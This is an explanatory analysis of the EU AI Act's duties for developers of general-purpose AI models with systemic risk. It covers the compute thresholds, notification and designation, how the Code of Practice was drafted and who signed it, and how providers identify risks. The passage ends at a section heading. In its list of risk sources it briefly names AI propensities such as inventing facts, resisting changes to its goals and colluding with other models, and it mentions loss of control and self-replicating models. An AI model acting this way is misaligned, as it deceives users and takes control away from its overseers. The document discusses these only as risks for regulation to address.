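# Systemic-risk assessment and documentation duties for frontier AI developers under EU law

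## Which models and developers the rules cover

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns finished AI systems, with duties that depend on their use. Software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, for example, faces stricter rules than most. Chapter V instead places duties on the companies behind general-purpose AI models, whatever the models are used for. These are the large trained models inside chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, Article 55 also requires its developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

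The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, while national authorities handle other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 3(47) of the AI Act, references to the office mean the Commission.

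The Act leaves many questions of scope open. The European Commission answered many of them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently should expect to defend its reading.

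### Models, systems and providers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. It has no general definition of a model, as the legal scholar Samuel Carey notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025). A model is the trained mathematical core, which becomes part of a system once someone adds the components people need to use it, such as a chat window. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on the GPT models. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives the GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of general-purpose models.

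Article 3(63), available on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

None of that gives a developer anything to measure, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* by the law firm Freshfields.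 The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were unrepresentative because they were non-commercial research models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the final threshold.

The facts of a case can override the rule of thumb. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. A specialised biology model such as ESM3, which generates proteins, may fall outside Chapter V for the same reason, regardless of how hazardous its field is.

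The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it, A is the provider. A remains the provider if it uploads its own model to a repository someone else hosts. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the European Commission wants to assess these cases individually. Providers outside the EU are also covered and must appoint a representative in the EU before release.

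Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The model can be made available as a download, or through a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software call the model). The Commission also counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

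A developer can become a provider without dealing with anyone in Europe. If it supplies a model to a firm outside the EU, and that firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model in the EU. If it has done so, the firm that sells the product becomes the provider.

### What makes a risk systemic

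Whether a developer has the heavier duties depends on two definitions. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the "most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 3(65) uses that term to define systemic risk.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. On a natural reading, that excludes harms that much weaker models could cause just as easily. The standard also changes over time because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a model that would have qualified in one year may not qualify a few years later.

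Next, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people use them, or from the negative effects they have, or could foreseeably have, on fundamental rights, public security, public health, safety or society as a whole. Because foreseeable effects count, a provider must deal with a danger before anyone has come to harm.

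Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it, and from there to their users. A weakness in a model used by a thousand chatbots could spread this way, unlike a mistake confined to one company's chatbot. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples, including lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and problems in controlling autonomous models.

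Carey doubts that systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, is a usable legal category. In finance, he observes, the term means a cascade of failures within a system of banks and markets, and regulators have past crises to study. The Act's version also covers harms from a model's interaction with society, which are speculative and diffuse. He calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive because it refers only to what the best models can do at the time. He concludes that the Act, which was supposed to reduce uncertainty, makes it a permanent part of the law.

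Carey argues that the Act leaves much of the decision about which harms count to developers, through their own risk assessments and a voluntary code of practice that they helped to shape. He expects them to favour risks that they can quantify, and cites a draft of the code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to an optional one. He also sees a gap between the rules for models and those for systems. The provider of a model with systemic risk has a long list of duties. Harm reaches people through products, but a company that builds a general-purpose product on that model mostly owes its users transparency, unless the product falls into a high-risk category.

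The argument about delegation is the hardest to answer because the definition in Article 3(65) names no risks. Carey's broader claim that the law gives companies no certainty in advance seems weaker given how the Act sorts models in practice.

### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. Judging whether capabilities are high-impact requires comparing the model with "the most advanced models", which is difficult, particularly before the model exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is therefore presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This threshold is a hundred times the one the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

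Estimating the total is not hard. For large language models of the dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter and token when the model makes a prediction in training, plus four more to work out how to correct it. Now suppose that a company plans a model, call it Model A, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

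6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Model A's training compute exceeds the threshold by a fifth. Its developer could check this figure by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. One example in the guidelines assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At those rates, 10,000 chips would take about 28 days to train Model A.

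The formula covers only the main training run, but the legal test is cumulative. It also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but another 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and synthetic data would put it over. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate (distillation). That last exclusion is generous, since a distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability.

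The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate. Model A's true figure could therefore be anywhere between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. The duty to notify depends on the estimate, so this uncertainty doesn't affect it.

So a developer can know quite early whether the presumption applies to it, and Carey overstates his case here. (He also describes FLOP as a speed per second, when the threshold is a total number of operations, but this barely affects his argument.) He is more convincing when he says that the number does not measure the risk itself. A model below 10^25 could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure, and one above it could be harmless. Developers may also shift computing power from training to use, which could make a model more capable without raising its count.

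The threshold is also becoming outdated. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can make the change itself through a delegated act, without reopening the law. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. In May 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review".

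The Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the training-compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. In a copy archived in May 2026, the European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the version of 18 July 2025.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

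Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters more because companies reserve computing power for a large training run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute use during training and afterwards.

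The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how it was calculated. For example, Model A's developer notifies the Commission on 1 October 2026 and plans to place the model on the EU market on 15 January 2027. The notification is on time only if the developer did not know before 17 September that Model A would cross the threshold.

The provider can use the same notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It would normally try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results (or forecasts of them) and details of the architecture and training data. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which should help a model like A that only just crosses it. Safeguards do not help the provider's case at this stage. If a model is harmless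 only because its developer has restricted it, the Commission treats the risk as present and the restriction as part of the provider's work to reduce it.

A provider's duties apply from the moment its model meets the condition, even if the provider contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Acceptance is conditional on the provider notifying the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially or its information turns out to be wrong. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision so that it can respond.

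Designation is for models that the presumption misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As Carey summarises them, these include:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles, and how autonomous and scalable it is
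- its reach in the EU market, with 10,000 registered business users as one marker, and its number of registered end-users

He complains that the Act does not specify whether a model must meet all the criteria or how to weigh them. The criticism is fair, but a strict formula would make designation much less useful for catching unexpected cases.

A designated provider's duties start when it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but the European Commission's *Article 52* text requires objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply from when the model first met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

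### New versions, other people's models and open release

Developers usually keep changing a model after they train it. They fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with others and release updates, and it is not obvious when the result is a new model with its own documentation duties. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and that everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model.

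If Model A's developer fine-tunes it in 2028, it still counts as the same model. The developer must keep the documentation up to date and keep assessing the risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The guidelines allow the developer to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

A company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Model A, that threshold would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying such a model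 must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, on the reasoning that the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk. Its technical documentation need only cover the modification.

Few modifications use anywhere near a third of the original model's training compute, as the Commission concedes. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports first-hand observations of institutions fine-tuning openly available models with modest data and far less compute than that, and quickly changing what the models could do. This exposes a weakness in the indicator, which measures the compute used for a modification, when the legal question is how much the model changed. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a modification that used little compute but drastically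 changed the model as significant. However, the Commission's question-and-answer page presents the threshold as the specific test and reassures businesses that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence, and its parameters, architecture and usage information must be public. Article 54 also exempts non-EU providers of such models from appointing a representative. The Commission reads the conditions strictly. A licence for research only does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large users to pay.

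These exemptions rest on the idea that an open model is already transparent. They have never covered the Article 55 duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, which publishing a model's parameters does not fulfil. Article 53(2) also excludes models with systemic risk from the documentation exemption. That exclusion remains in the consolidated text after the July 2026 amendments, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. The developer of Model A would therefore have the same duties whether it offered the model as a paid service or gave it away under the most permissive licence available.

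### Who is covered in late 2026

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. Other public evidence on who is covered is indirect. Carey put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at around twenty-five in 2025, all from private companies. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code of Practice. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's news report of 11 October 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*.

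These five developers are the most likely to be covered, but this is an inference. A company without a systemic-risk model may also sign the Code, and one that refuses to sign is still subject to the Act. The same report suggests that the rules may cover more developers. In late August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It has not named them, and a request does not prove that a company has a systemic-risk model or has broken the law. Deadlines can also differ between one developer's models, because those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

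## How the duties were written, 2021 to 2025

The systemic-risk duties were a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's April 2021 proposal set strict requirements for high-risk uses of AI but had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

### From no rules to binding duties

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this gap hard to ignore. The Council, where national ministers sit, and the directly elected European Parliament both had to agree to the law, but they took different approaches. The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems", but only once the Commission had adopted a further legal act to apply them. The Parliament wrote separate obligations for developers of "foundation models", an earlier name for large general-purpose models, and added general principles of trustworthy AI. It also wanted the AI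 Office to talk regularly with developers about good practice.

By autumn 2023 negotiators from the Council, Parliament and Commission were working on a tiered scheme, with stricter duties for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy then turned against it under pressure from their domestic AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), which warned that the reversal could jeopardise the whole Act. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were the companies with most at stake. The three governments set out their alternative in a "non-paper", an informal document for negotiators. It proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

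They argued mainly that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology. They also opposed "un-tested norms", according to TechInformed, and proposed that developers publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model. Supporters of binding rules objected that no outsider would check whether companies kept their promises. In a letter to the German government on 28 November 2023, a group of AI experts warned that dropping foundation models from the Act would be seen as a historic failure.

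The governments' argument works reasonably well for a hiring tool, where the danger depends on how the employer uses it. It is much weaker when someone asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen, because regulators have no separate application to classify. A company that builds on another firm's model also has limited means of finding out what that model can do, or of changing it.

The Commission offered a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Parliament and Council adopted the Act in 2024, with binding duties for all providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The Act leaves much of the detail to codes of practice, which neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed. The codes entered the text during the closed negotiations and apparently grew out of the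 three governments' paper. The Act also delays the Commission's enforcement powers until a year after the duties begin to apply, which is close to the sanction-free start the three governments had asked for.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs a code. Such a provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) to identify and mitigate systemic risks
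- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
- (c) keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

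The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, help interpret these duties but cannot create new ones. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should carry out the necessary evaluations, "in particular" before they first place the model on the market. Testing can be internal or independent and external, "as appropriate". Providers should also assess risks continuously, for example through risk-management policies, monitoring after release and cooperation with other companies in the value chain.

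The European Commission's *Recital 115* text makes the cybersecurity duty more concrete. Providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft of the model and attempts to get around its safety measures. The duty therefore covers mistakes by a company's own staff as well as intrusions. Providers can protect the model by securing its weights (the numbers that training produces), algorithms, servers and data sets.

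The Act's fullest list of systemic risks is in Recital 110, since Article 55 does not list them. The recital covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also covers harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and harm to privacy that threatens democratic values and human rights. This breadth mattered when the Code's drafters had to choose which risks every signatory would assess.

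The Act leaves much open. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable, how many days count as "undue delay" or when a provider needs outside testers. It refers to standardised evaluation protocols, although evaluation methods are still changing. The term "serious incident" fits Article 55 awkwardly, because Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these provisions, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential ones have more than one reasonable interpretation.

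### Who wrote the Code

Article 56 gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, to have a code of practice ready. The office opened a consultation on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting two months later.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the text as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and gave them legal advice and organisational support. Nine of them worked on what became the Safety and Security chapter. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, Matthias Samwald the one on risk assessment and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Most of the 13 were affiliated with institutions outside the EU.

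Model providers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. They attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants met the chairs mainly in large plenary sessions where few could speak, though any of them could ask for a separate meeting. Article 56(3) of the Act partly supports this arrangement, since it allows providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts may "support the process". Providers are also the only ones who have to comply. But the chairs controlled the text and did not need a consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed. Carey is right that developers helped to shape the code, though they did not write it.

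The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline.

### What changed between the drafts

The first draft of the Code of Practice had 36 pages. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) had 66 pages and 21 commitments, each divided into measures and often accompanied by key performance indicators. One indicator was the percentage of identified risks for which the provider had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) dropped the indicators and had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. The final Code has 12 commitments, 10 of them in the Safety and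 Security chapter. The loss of the indicators probably matters little, because many of them measured whether a document was complete, and a provider could have scored 100% with poor risk assessments.

The chairs explained many of their changes in notes to the second draft. Providers worried that sending a Model Report to the AI Office before release would amount to asking for permission. The chairs therefore made the report due when the provider places the model on the market, and only encouraged earlier submission. They also removed a requirement that the report match the document used for the company's internal decision, after some respondents argued that it would lead legal departments to demand approval before staff could research systemic risks. That objection was self-interested, but a rule that discourages companies from looking for dangers would defeat its purpose.

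Participants disagreed more sharply about external evaluation. Some wanted stricter requirements than the first draft contained, and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that mandatory tests could in effect become a system of approval before release. Other participants insisted on sufficient, mandatory external testing. In the *Second Draft*, the chairs tried to settle the dispute with a decision tree that showed when a provider needed an outside assessment. Providers could justify going without one in specific circumstances, and they could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

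The final Code makes external evaluation before release the default. A signatory can skip it for a given risk if it shows that its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. If it finds none, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is closer to what advocates of mandatory testing wanted, and it goes further than recital 114, which allows internal testing where appropriate. But the provider chooses the evaluators, and the AI Office does not have to approve the result before release. If Model A's developer signs the chapter, it will need outside evaluators working well before 15 January 2027 unless an exception applies.

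In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs said they had assumed when writing it that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They urged the Commission to update the compute threshold so that it would keep covering only the most advanced models. They also asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. If the threshold ends up covering many more companies, some of them will face requirements designed for much larger developers.

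### Catastrophic harm and fundamental rights

The fiercest dispute was about which risks every signatory must assess. The *Second Draft* included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" in its main list, and gave the example of a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products. It listed privacy infringements, surveillance and the spread of illegal content as additional risks to consider. The third draft moved discrimination to an optional list as well, the change that Carey criticised. Rights organisations wanted assessment of such risks to be compulsory and objected that the Code now prioritised preventing catastrophic harm over protecting fundamental rights. The final Code kept the four specified systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

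However, Appendix 1 of the final Safety and Security chapter did not return to the optional list. It names five types of risk that signatories must consider when identifying systemic risks, namely risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Signatories must list the risks of these types that could stem from their models, analyse them and decide which are systemic, so the Code does not let them ignore fundamental rights.

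The Code still treats the two groups of risks differently. Suppose Model A's developer learns that recruitment firms are building its model into their software. Discrimination against applicants then belongs on its list of possible risks. The developer may observe that older and weaker models produce the same bias, and conclude that the risk is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities, as a systemic risk must be under Article 3(65). It could then end its work on discrimination under the chapter without running any tests. It could not do the same for CBRN, because the Code treats CBRN and the other specified risks as systemic for every model in scope.

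Much of this imbalance comes from the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk is too narrow because it depends on what the most advanced models can do. The paper sees no clear reason to count large-scale discrimination, manipulation or hallucination (confident false output) only when it comes from those models. A biased model shared by many employers, lenders and platforms could distort decisions across all of them, even if it isn't among the most advanced. The paper prefers the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which includes negative effects on fundamental rights among the systemic risks that very large platforms must address.

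The chairs could not rewrite the definition in Article 3(65), and the European Commission's chapter directs signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in light of it when in doubt. But the definition did not force the chairs to take discrimination off the compulsory list. It mentions fundamental rights, and recital 110 lists discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. Manipulation stayed on the list even though weaker models can also manipulate people. The critics are right that removing discrimination was the drafters' choice and that it leaves more of the judgement about rights to the companies. In the Code's defence, other laws deal with discrimination, including the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software.

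The members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act had been among the Code's critics. They complained of intense lobbying but welcomed the final text as a compromise that kept core protections.

### What following the Code proves

The Code is voluntary, but under Article 55(2) of the Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the four duties until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission can still find that a signatory adhering to the Code has broken the law. The *Third Draft* stated that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and the final Code retains this wording.

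Only a harmonised standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties the standard covers. A European standards body writes these technical standards at the Commission's request. If a provider followed one, the Commission would have to assume that the provider complied unless it found evidence to the contrary. The recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces draws the same distinction between standards and codes. When the Code came out, no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed and the Commission had not requested one.

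Suppose Model A's developer follows every measure in the Safety and Security chapter, but its tests miss a dangerous cyber capability that a competent evaluator would have found. Following the chapter would count in the developer's favour, but it would not create a presumption that the developer had met Article 55(1)(a), and the Commission could examine the tests on their merits.

The Commission claims only that signatories of the Code will have more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. Signatories will get no presumption of conformity, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) correctly states. Summaries of the Code often get this wrong. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), for example, overstates the benefit when it refers to "the legal certainty provided to a signatory".

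On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code as adequate. This did not give the Code "general validity", which is a separate step in the Act as adopted in 2024. Article 56(6) provides for an assessment of adequacy, and then allows the Commission to give a code general validity through an implementing act, a formal legal measure with its own procedure. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that the endorsement gave the Code general validity. This mistake is common and understandable, since Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code without specifying which step counts as approval. The Commission treats the assessment of adequacy as enough for signatories to rely on the Code, which makes sense because the Code's legal effect here is only as evidence.

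The main practical benefit of signing the Code is a different kind of supervision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. It may also take their commitments into account when setting a fine, although adherence does not rule one out. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects them to explain how these measures fulfil the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

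This makes the Code something of a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Latham & Watkins expects the AI Office to look for comparable standards from them, but points out that holding them to the Code's specific requirements would undermine its voluntary nature. The two may be hard to separate in practice. For example, a non-signatory that omits external evaluation has not broken any promise, but it still has to persuade the Commission that its internal tests satisfy Article 55.

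### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies initially signed the full Code. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21. A signatory may withdraw at any time, which might explain part of the difference. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Cohere and Black Forest Labs. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed too, although they had campaigned against binding rules in 2023. The list does not include Meta or large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

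A signature covers the text as it stood when the company signed. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In the statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes, it said that it supported AI safety, but it considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. The Act does not clearly provide for this choice. Article 56(7) lets providers without systemic-risk models limit themselves to the general duties, which is the opposite case. The European Commission nevertheless accepts xAI's partial signature, and requires the company to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

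Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, Euronews, 2025; *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

Both complaints have some merit. The default of external evaluation is stricter than anything in Article 55, and Latham & Watkins also finds that the Code leaves questions open, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. But "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration for the Safety and Security chapter. Recitals 114 and 115 already mention risk-management policies, monitoring after release and protection against model theft, and a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks would mean little without a procedure for doing so. Refusing to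 sign also doesn't remove the uncertainty that Kaplan complained about. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk, it has the same four duties as the signatories and must work out for itself what will satisfy the Commission.

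## How a provider must identify and analyse systemic risks

The Code gives its signatories a procedure for evaluating a model and assessing its risks, which Article 55(1) of the AI Act does not set out. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory identifies the systemic risks its model poses (Commitment 2), then analyses each one so that it can decide whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 3).

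When the Code came out in July 2025, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice. It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Practice may have improved since then.

### Light tests in development, a full assessment before release

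A signatory must complete the whole process at least once before it places a model on the market, and again if later events undermine its conclusions. It can reuse any earlier work on the model that is still valid.

Long before release, a signatory must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its Framework. These points can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute the model may use to answer a request, or which tools it can operate. The tests may be fully automated and do not have to meet the quality standards in Appendix 3 of the chapter.

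Model A's training run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer might run an automated set of cyber and biology questions after every 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which makes four rounds, and add a fifth before staff first connect the model to the internet. If the third round shows a sudden improvement at finding software flaws, the developer should widen or deepen the tests, or go straight to a full assessment.

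How much early testing achieves depends on the developer, because the Code sets no minimum number of trigger points and specifies no test result that requires a full assessment. But early tests can catch dangers that a test just before release would catch too late, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and thieves could steal it during that time.

### Building the list of risks

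Every signatory's list of systemic risks starts with the four specified risks, which include CBRN and harmful manipulation. To identify other risks, the signatory considers the five broad types in Appendix 1, which include risks to public health and to society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to public mental health or the environment, threats to economic security, concentration of power, and "non-human welfare".

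The signatory must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information that the AI Office or the scientific panel has published or sent to it directly, so it would struggle to justify omitting a danger that the AI Office had publicised. The chapter's recitals add a precautionary principle, under which signatories should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and research progress. A risk that looks small with today's users may therefore still belong on the list if use is growing quickly.

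The signatory then narrows the list by looking at the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they are simply the three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Six others contribute to the judgement. The risk may:

- grow with the model's capabilities
- grow with its reach
- materialise faster than anyone can respond
- set off other risks
- be difficult or impossible to reverse
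- let a few people or events cause disproportionate harm

The Code does not explain how to weigh these six, so two signatories could reach different conclusions about the same risk.

Signatories must also look at where each risk comes from. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as plan over long periods or operate a computer. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as invent facts, resist changes to its goals or collude with other models. Affordances are what its configuration and surroundings make possible, which depends on factors such as its tools, its computing power and the degree of human oversight. The Code groups affordances with other contextual sources, such as the number of users and how easily someone can remove the safeguards. A skill that is harmless in a chat window may become dangerous once the model is connected to a company's servers, so a signatory that looked only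 at test scores would miss part of the risk.

Suppose several companion apps plan to use Model A, and its developer lists emotional dependence as a possible risk to public mental health. The sources of this risk would include the model's persuasiveness (a capability), its tendency to tell people what they want to hear (a propensity) and the apps' millions of users. The risk grows with reach and may be hard to reverse. But, as with discrimination in recruitment software, the developer can remove it from the list if older and weaker models create just as much dependence. The developer should keep it on the list if people become markedly more attached to models as capable as Model A. The Code does not specify how much evidence the developer needs to remove or keep the risk.

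For each remaining risk, the signatory develops scenarios describing how the risk might materialise. In one cyber offence scenario for Model A, a moderately skilled criminal group might pay for access to the model, use it to find a flaw in software that many hospitals run, and attack all those hospitals in one night.

In a single sentence, the Code requires only that the number and detail of these scenarios be "appropriate". They deserve more attention because they affect the tests that follow. A signatory must draw out its model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenarios could, so it faces an easier test if it imagines only unskilled attackers.

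### From evidence to an estimate

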